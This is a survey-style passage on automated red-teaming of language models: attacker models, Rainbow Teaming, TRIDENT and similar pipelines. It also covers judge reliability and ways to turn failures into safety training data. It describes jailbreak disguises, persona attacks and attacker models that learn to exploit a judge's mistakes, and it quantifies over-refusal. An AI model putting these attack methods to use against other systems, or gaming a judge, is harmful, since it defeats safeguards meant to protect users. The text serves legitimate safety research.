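### Training a model to attack

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried four methods of generating prompts on a 280-billion-parameter chatbot at DeepMind. Unlike the two pipelines above, three of these methods learn from the target's responses. The attacker and the chatbot used the same underlying language model, and a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

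In the simplest method, the attacker continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of 500,000 distinct questions, 18,444 (3.7%) got an offensive reply. The next method placed five of these questions in the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with a score of 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.1. This method got offensive replies more often, and its questions were about as varied. Fine-tuning the attacker on the questions that had got offensive replies worked about as often but produced less variety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for offensive replies, got them more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word.

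Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain this collapse. Once the attacker finds a few prompts that work, ordinary reinforcement learning makes them more probable, and nothing in the reward favours looking for others. They changed what the attacker maximises:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x\mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\right]$$

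Here $\pi$ is the attacker, $z$ its instructions, $x$ the prompt it writes, $y$ the target's response and $R$ the judge's score. The second term penalises the attacker for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the prompts close to natural language. The third rewards randomness. The $B_i$ are novelty rewards, which fall as $x$ becomes more similar to prompts from earlier in training. One compares sequences of words, and the other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Suppose one attack always scores 0.9 and another 0.8. The attacker settles on the first without novelty rewards, but with them the second becomes the better choice once repetition has lowered the first's total reward by more than 0.1.

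In the team's tests, the new objective produced more varied prompts without lowering the success rate. The team also reports that an attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat. That result is doubtful, because the four responses printed with it are polite and confused rather than toxic. In one, the model denies that college football is a real activity. The classifier gave that response a 51% probability of being toxic and the other three between 85% and 94%. An attacker that maximises a classifier's score will find the classifier's mistakes as well as the target model's, and novelty rewards only encourage it to find different mistakes.

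The topic is also hard to control, because the attacker favors whichever topics earn reward most easily. Padmakumar and colleagues deal with this by stating a goal in the attacker's instructions. A larger model wrote examples of each goal, ways to disguise a request, and the rubric for judging success. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 sets of instructions for training. The trained attacker succeeded more often than the original model, including on goals absent from its training. For those goals, the team measured success with separate detectors that were not part of the reward.

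### Filling a grid

Another way to stop the search from collapsing is to reserve a place for each kind of attack. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, use a grid with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the strongest prompt found so far for that combination. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor, describes the method as an older evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, with language models doing the work. One iteration goes as follows:

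1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, and picks another cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak.
2. A model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. If the result is too similar to the original prompt, the program discards it.
4. The target model responds, and a judge compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that led to the less safe response keeps the place.

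In the address case, the grid might hold a successful prompt under "privacy" that falsely claims an official position, and the mutator could adapt it into a request about fraud. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch instead of reusing earlier ones did worse. The judge compares two responses instead of scoring one because a score can reach its maximum, and the search then can't identify a better prompt.

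After 2,000 iterations, or 20 for each prompt kept, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, as judged by GPT-4. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat worked 64% of the time on the less robust Mistral 7B, but those found against Mistral worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat. Developers who search against a less robust model may therefore collect prompts that the model they want to train already resists.

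The team also used the prompts for training. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of the resulting prompts with safe responses, and tested it on the other 300. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, the rate was 39%. The 300 test prompts came from searches against the original model, so testing on them revealed little about what a new search could find.

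The grid includes at least one attempt at every combination of its categories, but nothing outside them. One prompt per cell is also a small sample, since a cell may contain several failure modes.

### Varying the speaker as well

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao et al., 2025) varies the wording, the harmful intent and the disguise in one pipeline. The pipeline starts with 14 categories of harmful intent. An uncensored model writes a scenario for a category, infers a character from the scenario, and invents related characters, each with an occupation, personality and life history. The model then plays each character and writes requests that character might make. A politician and a hacker would word their requests differently and probably want different things.

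This produced TRIDENT-Core, with 26,311 prompts and responses. For a second dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, the team disguised each request in six ways, using published methods. They picked one version at random and used it in place of the original if it got past Llama-3.1-8B. TRIDENT-Edge has 18,773 examples.

Llama-3.1-8B had a 20% lower attack success rate and an average harm score about 14% lower after fine-tuning on TRIDENT-Edge than after fine-tuning on data from Jiang and colleagues, the best of the alternatives. The comparison does not isolate the effect of more varied prompts, because Wu and colleagues chose the disguises that worked on the same model they later trained, and their safe responses came from GPT-4o-mini rather than the older GPT-3.5.

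The characters broaden the range of topics, but every disguise comes from methods already in the literature. A filter also keeps only the requests that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels unsafe. It will tend to discard harmful requests that the classifier misses, which may be the ones a target model is most likely to answer.

### Moving away from earlier prompts in embedding space

In a method called IMAGINE, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) train a series of generators, each to write prompts unlike those of the generators before it, without naming the kinds of variety they want. The IMAGINE and ReverseGen papers share the main title *Forewarned is Forearmed*, but the methods are unrelated.

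The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 600 pairs, each with a direct harmful prompt and a version that hides the intent in a scenario. They then trained six copies of this model in turn. Generator $t$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t = 0.2\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{con}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topic}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$$

All three losses use embeddings. $\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{con}}$ is the average distance among the new prompts minus their average distance from the prompts of generator $i$, so lowering it moves the new prompts, as a group, away from the old ones. That alone could produce nonsense or harmless text, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ pulls the new prompts toward known harmful requests and away from safe ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{topic}}$ stops them from copying the harmful requests.

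Liu and colleagues added 3,000 of these prompts to samples from existing safety datasets, trained small models on the mixture, and attacked them with published methods. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B with one of those datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF. GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM are automated attacks.

| Training data | GPTFuzz | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100% | 100% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90% | 100% |
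| PKU-SafeRLHF and simple rewrites | 92% | 86% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF and IMAGINE | 0% | 84% |
| IMAGINE alone | 90% | 92% |

Combining the two datasets stopped GPTFuzz completely, and neither came close to that alone. Against ReNeLLM, the combination was hardly better than simple rewrites. The generators never receive a target model's responses, so they cannot identify which new regions contain failures. The model may handle a prompt well even when that prompt is very different from all the others.

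### Starting from reported incidents

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) bases its prompts on documented incidents instead of having a model invent harmful situations from what it already associates with harm. The incidents come from AIAAIC, a public collection of cases in which AI and automated systems caused harm or controversy. A language model chooses a subtopic, the program retrieves matching incidents, and the model writes adversarial prompts based on them. Each prompt must pass checks that it belongs to the area under test, that the source supports its label, and that its quality is high enough. A panel of small models then answers the prompts, and the results guide the next round.

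SSP-Bench was built to test models, and its fresh prompts revealed differences that fixed tests had hidden. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of safe responses fell from 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The gap between these two models was 1.1 points on the fixed tests, where nearly all scores are close to the maximum.

A developer could use the same prompts for training but would need to change the final selection, which gives the most weight to separability. If a share $p$ of the models passes a prompt, its separability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 0.25, when half the models pass and zero when they all fail. A prompt that every model fails is of little use for ranking models but may be among the most valuable for training.

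Prompts based on incident reports cover harms that have already happened, but they leave out harms that nobody has noticed or reported and harms that only a more capable model could cause.

### What people still add

People supply much of the raw material for these methods. Chatbot users invented the tactics that Jiang and colleagues mined, and researchers named the first 35 of them. People also wrote up the incidents behind SSP-Bench.

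It is less clear how much people add by attacking models directly. Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) consider human red teaming a key part of evaluation, because people are creative and write the kinds of input that real users would. But they did not compare their attacker with people, so this is an informed opinion. Perez and colleagues did compare their attacker models' questions with those of paid human adversaries, and the results suggest that people and models find different failures. One attacker trained by reinforcement learning matched the people in both success and variety, but 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% for any of the trained attackers. The target was a chatbot from 2021, and today's attacker models are far stronger.

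Writing successful attacks by hand also gets harder as models improve. Ganguli and colleagues found that assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful responses as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters.

People are also useful for checking automatic judges. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied Rainbow Teaming to cybersecurity, the automatic judge counted every prompt as a success against all four target models. Human experts put the success rate at 80% for two of the models and at 92% and 94% for the other two.

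### Removing duplicates and unsuitable prompts

All these methods produce near-copies. Samvelyan and colleagues measured the effect by turning off the filter that compares each new prompt with the one it came from. The attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap between prompts in the grid also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 (1 means identical wording), because the search had copied its best prompts into many cells.

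Developers commonly detect duplicate prompts in two ways. One uses BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. BLEU detects near-copies, such as two requests for an address that differ only in the name and city, but it misses paraphrases and translations. The other method compares embeddings, which recognises more paraphrases but can remove too many prompts. For example, a plain request for an address and the same request with a false claim to be an official have similar meanings, but the model refuses one and answers the other. If a developer deletes either one, the data no longer shows that the false claim changes the model's response.

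The choice of which prompts to compare also matters. Samvelyan and colleagues compare each prompt only with its parent, which takes little compute but misses copies that arise separately. Wu and colleagues compare each new prompt with every existing one, which would take up to 1.3 billion comparisons for a dataset the size of SAGE-RT's. Deniz and colleagues remove prompts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95, then require a minimum distance between the prompts they select.

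Other filters remove prompts that are malformed, off-topic, harmless or unsuccessful. Removing unsuccessful prompts needs particular care. It raises the proportion of prompts that cause failures, but it ties the dataset to one target and one judge, and it can skew the topics, as it did in the question-answering experiments of Kaushik and colleagues. A developer can reduce these problems by labelling unsuccessful prompts instead of deleting them, and by having people read a sample of what each filter removes.

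### The methods compared

Whether a method needs a target model explains much of the difference in how much it costs and how well its prompts match a particular model's weaknesses.

| Method | Needs a target model? | Cost | Control over topic | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a taxonomy (SAGE-RT) | No | Low; no search or training | High | Approaches outside the preset types; many prompts that cause no failure |
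| Mining and recombining (WildTeaming) | Only a weak one, to filter the logs | Moderate; a large chat log and a model to read it, then cheap rewriting | High, through the direct prompts supplied | Attacks over several turns or through an agent's tools |
| Training an attacker (Perez, Hong, Padmakumar and their colleagues) | Yes, throughout | High; a training run with a target response to every attempt | Low, unless the instructions state a goal | Failures that are harder to find than the first few |
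| Filling a grid (Rainbow Teaming) | Yes, throughout | High; about 20 iterations per prompt kept | High, within the grid | Anything outside the grid's categories |
| Varying speaker, intent and disguise (TRIDENT) | Only to select disguises | Moderate; several model calls per prompt | Moderate; characters can lead to new topics | New disguises; harms that the safety classifier misses |
| Embedding space (IMAGINE) | No | Moderate; seven small generators to train | Moderate, through the harmful requests supplied | No check that the prompts cause failures |
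| Reported incidents (SSP-Bench) | A panel of models | Moderate; the panel answers every candidate | High, where reports exist | Harms that nobody has reported yet |
| Human red-teamers | Yes | Highest per prompt | High, with clear instructions | Scale, and areas outside the team's knowledge |

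## Judging the failure and writing the correct response

A red-team prompt becomes a training example only after someone has judged the target model's response to be wrong and supplied a better one. Misjudging the response means either discarding a real failure or "correcting" a good response, and a poor correction can replace one fault with another.

### What counts as a failure

Whether a response is a failure depends on the policy, the written rules for how the model should behave. In cybersecurity, people who test a company's defences with its permission do much the same things as attackers. In its safeguards framework for the model Fable 5, Anthropic explains that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expects to block high-risk help with such work until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Giving such help for an authorised test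 is therefore a failure under this policy, but refusing it could be a failure in a model sold only to vetted security firms.

Small labeling decisions also change the measured refusal rate. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had to classify responses that redirect a harmful request toward preventing the harm, for example by explaining how to protect card data to someone who asked how to steal it. Counting these responses as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

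Reasonable rules also differ on the invented home address in Ganguli and colleagues' data. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had annotators judge whether the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong, so those annotators would label the response harmful. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, ask what the user would still have to supply to do harm. Someone with an invented address still has to find the real one, so by that standard the response gave almost no help.

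Oathout and colleagues work at the data company Scale AI, where graders give each conversation two scores. They first score the request from the prompt alone, because the same prompt can look more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user then needs only a target. The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. Providing a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity failure if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

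Separate scores also help with writing the correction. If a model answers a defensive question with attack code, it should have given a helpful defensive answer. If it describes a method to someone who has named a victim, it should have refused. A single "harmful" label would not distinguish these failures. Scale AI's graders also ignore cover stories and score what the user asks for, so the claim to be an official would not make the address request more acceptable.

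### How many flagged responses are real failures

Suppose a target model fails on 1% of 10,000 prompts. A judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good responses. It flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 198 of the 9,900 good responses. Only 90 of the 288 flagged responses, or 31%, are real failures. With a failure rate of $p$, a judge that catches a share $r$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good responses gives

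$$\text{share of flagged responses that are real failures} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

If the model failed on 30% of the prompts, 95% of the flagged responses would be real failures.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench safety test, built to detect harmful responses. The other three were small general-purpose chat models given a short grading instruction. The classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real failures. But about 45% of the 596 responses were harmful, so a developer can't expect the same precision where failures are rarer. The table shows each judge's error rates, calculated from Gao's results, and what they would mean at two other failure rates.

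| Judge | Failures caught | Good responses wrongly flagged | Real share of flagged responses, 1% failure rate | Real share of flagged responses, 30% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 2% | 31% | 95% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 6% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 5% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 16% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 9% | 80% |

The figures for a 1% failure rate are probably too pessimistic. Many of Gao's responses came from attacks, whereas most responses from a model that rarely fails would be refusals or ordinary answers, which are easier to judge. The comparison still suggests using the classifier as a first filter. A reviewer can remove its false alarms later, but would never see the failures that a chat model missed if it were the first filter. Gao did not tune the grading instruction, so a better one might catch more failures.

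Failure rates near 1% also occur on adversarial prompts. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, covering 20 adversarial tactics, on six models. The worst model, which had downloadable weights, broke the rules on 44% of the prompts. The two best closed models each did so on under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. For either of these models, a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of good responses would add about 37 false failures, so judges need to be more accurate as target models become safer.

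### What judges get wrong

Bin Safi gave eight judge models the same 900 responses to label as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with a reference judge on 78.0% of the responses but labelled none of them as compliance, while the reference judge labelled 128 that way. Overall agreement was still high because 71.6% of the responses were refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed almost as often.

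The three smallest judges labelled most compliant responses as evasions, apparently because of how the responses were framed. Across the two sets, the reference judge found 41 compliant responses to attacks with a fictional framing, but Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B labelled none of them as compliant. A developer who relied on either judge would miss the failures that the fictional framing caused. Bin Safi's remedy is to report how often each judge uses each label, which exposes the problem without human labels.

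Without the three smallest judges, the highest compliance rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably missed failures too. In a small check weighted to represent each full set, people counted 27.1% and 28.2% of responses as compliant, while the reference judge counted 16.5% and 14.9% of the same responses as compliant.

Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged, and used them to test four other judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges averaged only slightly better than chance, partly because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. But a developer faces the same situation when using a second judge to sort the responses the first one flagged.

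In the 31% example, adding a second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would leave 81 real failures and about four false ones. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the four judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but at most 30% accurate on responses that all the others got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

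*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Human reviewers labelled 136 of 300 responses unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150. Totals this close may be good enough for estimating a failure rate, but the individual verdicts matter for training data. With these totals, the reviewers and GPT-4o could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 responses.

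Developers can adjust a judge's instructions until its labels match human labels, but they then need to test it on new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for a non-safety task that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it and 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Why attackers learn the judge's mistakes

An attacker model trained against a judge receives a reward whenever the judge flags the target's response, whether or not the response is harmful. Suppose one prompt causes a real failure 5% of the time. With the judge from the example, the attacker's average reward for this prompt is $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.02$, or about 0.06. Another prompt never causes a failure but leads to oddly worded responses, 40% of which the judge wrongly flags. The average reward for that prompt is 0.40, so training moves the attacker towards it. The judge's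 low average error rate doesn't prevent this, because the attacker searches for the prompts on which the error rate is highest. As the target becomes safer, a larger share of the reward comes from the judge's mistakes.

The confused responses about college football that Hong and colleagues' attacker collected fit this pattern. Schwinn and colleagues found a similar sign when they compared two related attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, only one of which uses a judge's feedback during its search. A judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time for the attack without feedback and 48% of the time for the attack with it, where chance is 50%. This is suggestive, but it comes from only one judge and one target model.

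Trying many prompts and keeping any that the judge flags has the same effect without any training. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Even a judge that wrongly flags one good response in 1,000 would produce about ten false successes over that many attempts. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the team corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

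*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and lists exploitation of the judge as a fundamental difficulty. The team checked its results with people and with a judge that was not used in training. A separate judge helps only where its mistakes differ from the training judge's, so people should still read a sample of the flagged responses before anyone writes corrections.

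### Ways to write the correct response

The easiest correction to write is a fixed refusal, the same for every prompt. It is certain to be safe, but in the address case it would omit the formal channels that a real official could use. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, used fixed refusals as a baseline for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the model was trained on 1,000 examples, the average success rate of attacks on four safety tests fell from 66.70% to 27.41%. The model's average score on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge also fell, from 64.73 to 59.86.

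A developer can instead ask the target model for a better response by adding a reminder to be safe, then leave the reminder out of the training row, as ReverseGen does. The response is in the model's own style, so training on it is less likely to change how the model writes. In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the model expands a short human-written constraint into a fuller set and follows that set when answering each instruction, which requires fewer than 50 human annotations. But if the model doesn't recognise a disguised request even with the reminder, its new response may repeat the failure, so a judge should check that response too.

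**Critique and revision.** Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model correct its own responses. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a red-team prompt, often harmfully. The assistant then criticises its answer using a principle from a written list, rewrites it, and repeats this with other principles. The team used about 183,000 red-team prompts. People wrote about 42,000 of them, and a model generated the rest. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose the better of two responses, and these choices became the preference data for reinforcement learning.

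The red-team prompts elicit bad answers for the model to criticise. In the address case, the model might point out that its answer reveals private information to someone whose identity nobody has checked. It would then revise the answer to remove the address and explain why. The method can't correct a problem that the model fails to notice.

**Answering with the policy, then removing it.** In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI give a reasoning model the relevant safety policy along with the prompt. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples. The team then removes the policy from the prompt and trains on what remains. With $s$ as the policy, $x$ the prompt, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer,

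$$(c,y) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(c,y \mid x)$$

Training concentrates on cases where the model behaves well only when the policy is in its context, because cases where the policy doesn't change the response provide little training signal.

*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also removes the rules before training, but does not require written reasoning about them. It selects 8 to 13 rules at a time from OpenAI's published specification for its models. One model writes attack prompts, another answers them, and a judge checks each answer against the rules. When an answer breaks a rule, the target model answers the same prompt with the rules included. The training row contains the prompt and both answers.

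The team repeated this for ten sets of rules and trained a separate model on each. The average compliance score rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. Each row cost about four cents, so a developer can afford to make new data when the rules change. However, the rule-breaking answer comes from another model, and the target model might have handled the prompt correctly. In the published algorithm, the judge checks the rule-breaking answer but not the one meant to follow the rules.

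**Explaining the attack.** Shen and colleagues add an analysis of the attack to each refusal. An attacker rewrites 1,000 harmful requests until each one gets past a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The same model, now acting as a teacher, identifies the harmful request in each prompt, explains how the wording hides it, works out why a model should refuse, and writes a refusal. For the address prompt, the analysis would identify the private address as the goal and the unverified claim to hold office as the disguise. A smaller student model trains on both the analysis and the refusal.

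The student was the same 7-billion-parameter model as in the fixed-refusal baseline. Its average attack success rate fell from 66.70% to 6.66%. When the team kept the same prompts but trained on the refusals alone, the rate fell only to 62.64%. Leaving out any one of the three parts of the analysis gave rates between 30% and 34%. The response clearly mattered a lot here, and Anthropic has also reported that response quality matters more than the prompt. But the plain refusals did much worse than the baseline's fixed refusals, which came with a short line of reasoning, so part of the gain may come from giving a reasoning model any reasoning to imitate.

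The student's average score on the mathematics, science and knowledge tests hardly changed, at 65.17, but those tests don't measure whether it refuses harmless requests. The attacks had worked on the teacher, but the student might have resisted some of them. The teacher's explanations are only plausible guesses. If an explanation is wrong about which feature of a prompt made the attack work, the student would learn to watch for the wrong feature.

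### Adding a response to avoid

All these methods produce a response to imitate. With the target's original failure as a response to avoid, the address case can also become a preference pair:

| Field | SFT row | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user who claims to be an official asks for a fictitious person's home address | The same |
| Good response | "I can't share a private person's home address, and I can't confirm who is asking. If you need it for official work, your office can request it from the authority that holds the record." | The same |
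| Rejected response | None | An answer that accepts the claim and gives a fictitious street address |
| Effect of training | Makes the good response more probable | Makes the good response more probable relative to the rejected one |

The same pair can also help repair a reward model that scores the disclosure too highly.

Preference training raises the probability of the good response relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall even when the good response becomes less probable. For example, in direct preference optimisation (DPO) with $\beta = 0.1$, if training lowers the log-probability of the good response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 30, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.059. Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the good response counteracts this.

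Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, paired a refusal with a harmful response to the same prompt, using prompts from an Anthropic dataset. A safety classifier removed any pair in which the good response was unsafe or the rejected one was safe. Their training method, SimPO, compares the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T'}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

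Here $y^+$ is the good response with $T$ tokens, $y^-$ is the rejected response with $T'$ tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the good response should outscore the rejected one. Averaging matters because refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. Suppose a 20-token refusal has an average log-probability of −1 per token and a 200-token harmful answer has −0.5. Their totals are −20 and −100, so the refusal seems far more probable just because it is shorter. The harmful answer is more probable per token, so the loss on the averages stays high until training changes that.

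The average harmful rate on four tests fell from 37.14% to 7.63% for a version of Alpaca, and from 35.35% to 16.88% for Mistral-7B. Scores on three general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by at most 0.2 points. When Chae and colleagues used rejected responses from other sources, Alpaca's harmful rate ranged from 10.50% to 31.35%, and one source raised Mistral's to 41.20%. Training against a harmful response therefore does not always help. The team left out newer Llama and Qwen models because they were already too well aligned for further training to show much benefit, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

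Researchers disagree about how different the two responses should be. Xu and colleagues want an extreme contrast, because the two responses in many existing pairs differ only slightly in harmfulness and the labels are often unreliable. Wang and colleagues prefer similar responses, which they expect to teach a model exactly where a rule applies. For the address prompt, an extreme pair could be a refusal and a long file on the person, while a closer pair could be the same refusal and a response that declines politely but then mentions the street. Neither team compared the two kinds of pair directly. Similar pairs seem more useful for subtle failures, but they depend more on an accurate judge.

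Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, made pairs for failures that occur when a prompt gives the model a persona, a character to play. The rejected response is the harmful answer that the target gave in character, and the good response is a safe answer to the same request. They trained on 10,000 such pairs, 10,000 ordinary safety pairs and 15,000 harmless examples. They rewrote the responses in a third of the harmless examples in the voice of a random persona, so that the model would not treat every persona as a sign of harm. The training loss combines DPO and SFT with a third term:

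$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p,q)\right)$$

Here $q$ is the harmful request and $p$ the persona. The last term measures how much the persona changes the model's response. During each update, the team holds fixed the distribution without the persona, so training moves the in-character response towards the usual refusal and not the other way round.

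On personas outside the training data, the average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.1% to 5.4%. Without the third term it fell to 9.9%, so the pairs and the SFT data accounted for most of the improvement. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1%. The same judge, WildGuard, identified the original failures and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from avoiding what WildGuard flags, including its mistakes.

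The third term would suit the address case, because the model already refuses the plain request and an unverified claim to hold office should not change its answer. It would not suit the cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's framework if the developer could verify who was asking, because the right response would then depend on the user's authorisation. Training the model to ignore that information would teach it to refuse people it should help.

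## Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

An assistant that learns to refuse to give a private address to someone posing as an official may also refuse to give a real council clerk the address of the town hall. Refusing requests that the model should have answered is called over-refusal. It happens most with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or form. The usual remedy is to add such prompts to the training data with helpful answers.

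### Why attacks alone teach surface features

In a dataset made only of attacks, every good response is a refusal, so a model can fit the data by refusing everything. If officials are mentioned only in harmful requests, the model can also fit the data by refusing any prompt that mentions an official.

A toy model with three parameters makes this concrete. Let the log-odds that the model refuses a prompt be

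$$z = b + w_c\,c + w_h\,h$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains a surface cue, such as a claim to be an official, and $h$ is 1 if the request is harmful. Suppose $b$ starts at −3 and both weights start at zero, so the model refuses 5% of all prompts. Every attack has $c = h = 1$, so gradient descent raises all three parameters by equal amounts. Once each has risen by 2, attacks have $z = 3$ and the model refuses 95% of them. A harmless prompt with the cue then has $z = 1$, and the model refuses it 73% of the time.

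| Training data | Attacks refused | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Attacks only | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Attacks and ordinary harmless prompts | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Attacks, ordinary prompts and look-alikes | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Ordinary harmless prompts bring $b$ back to −3, but $w_c$ and $w_h$ still rise together, to 3 each. Only the look-alikes force all the weight onto $h$, because only they contain the cue without the harm.

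Training a model only on attacks can make it refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on attacks alone, it refused all of them, along with 96.4% of loose paraphrases that dropped details such as the filing cabinet. When harmless data carried 80% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71.4% of the rewrites and 45.4% of the loose paraphrases.

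According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse other prompts that it represents in a similar way, even harmless ones. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but models in the experiment also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that seemed toxic. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

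### What a small increase in refusals costs

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Safety training cuts the share of harmful requests that it answers from 10% to 5%, which prevents 50 harmful answers. If the training also raises wrongful refusals by one percentage point, the model refuses 9,990 more of the 999,000 harmless requests, about 200 for each harmful answer prevented. With a harmful share $q$, a fall of $\Delta a$ in the rate of harmful answers and a rise of $\Delta r$ in the rate of wrongful refusals,

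$$\text{extra refusals per harmful answer prevented} = \frac{(1-q)\,\Delta r}{q\,\Delta a}$$

The example assumes a starting rate of 10 harmful answers per 100,000 requests, which is within the range that Williams and colleagues found across categories for GPT-5.4.

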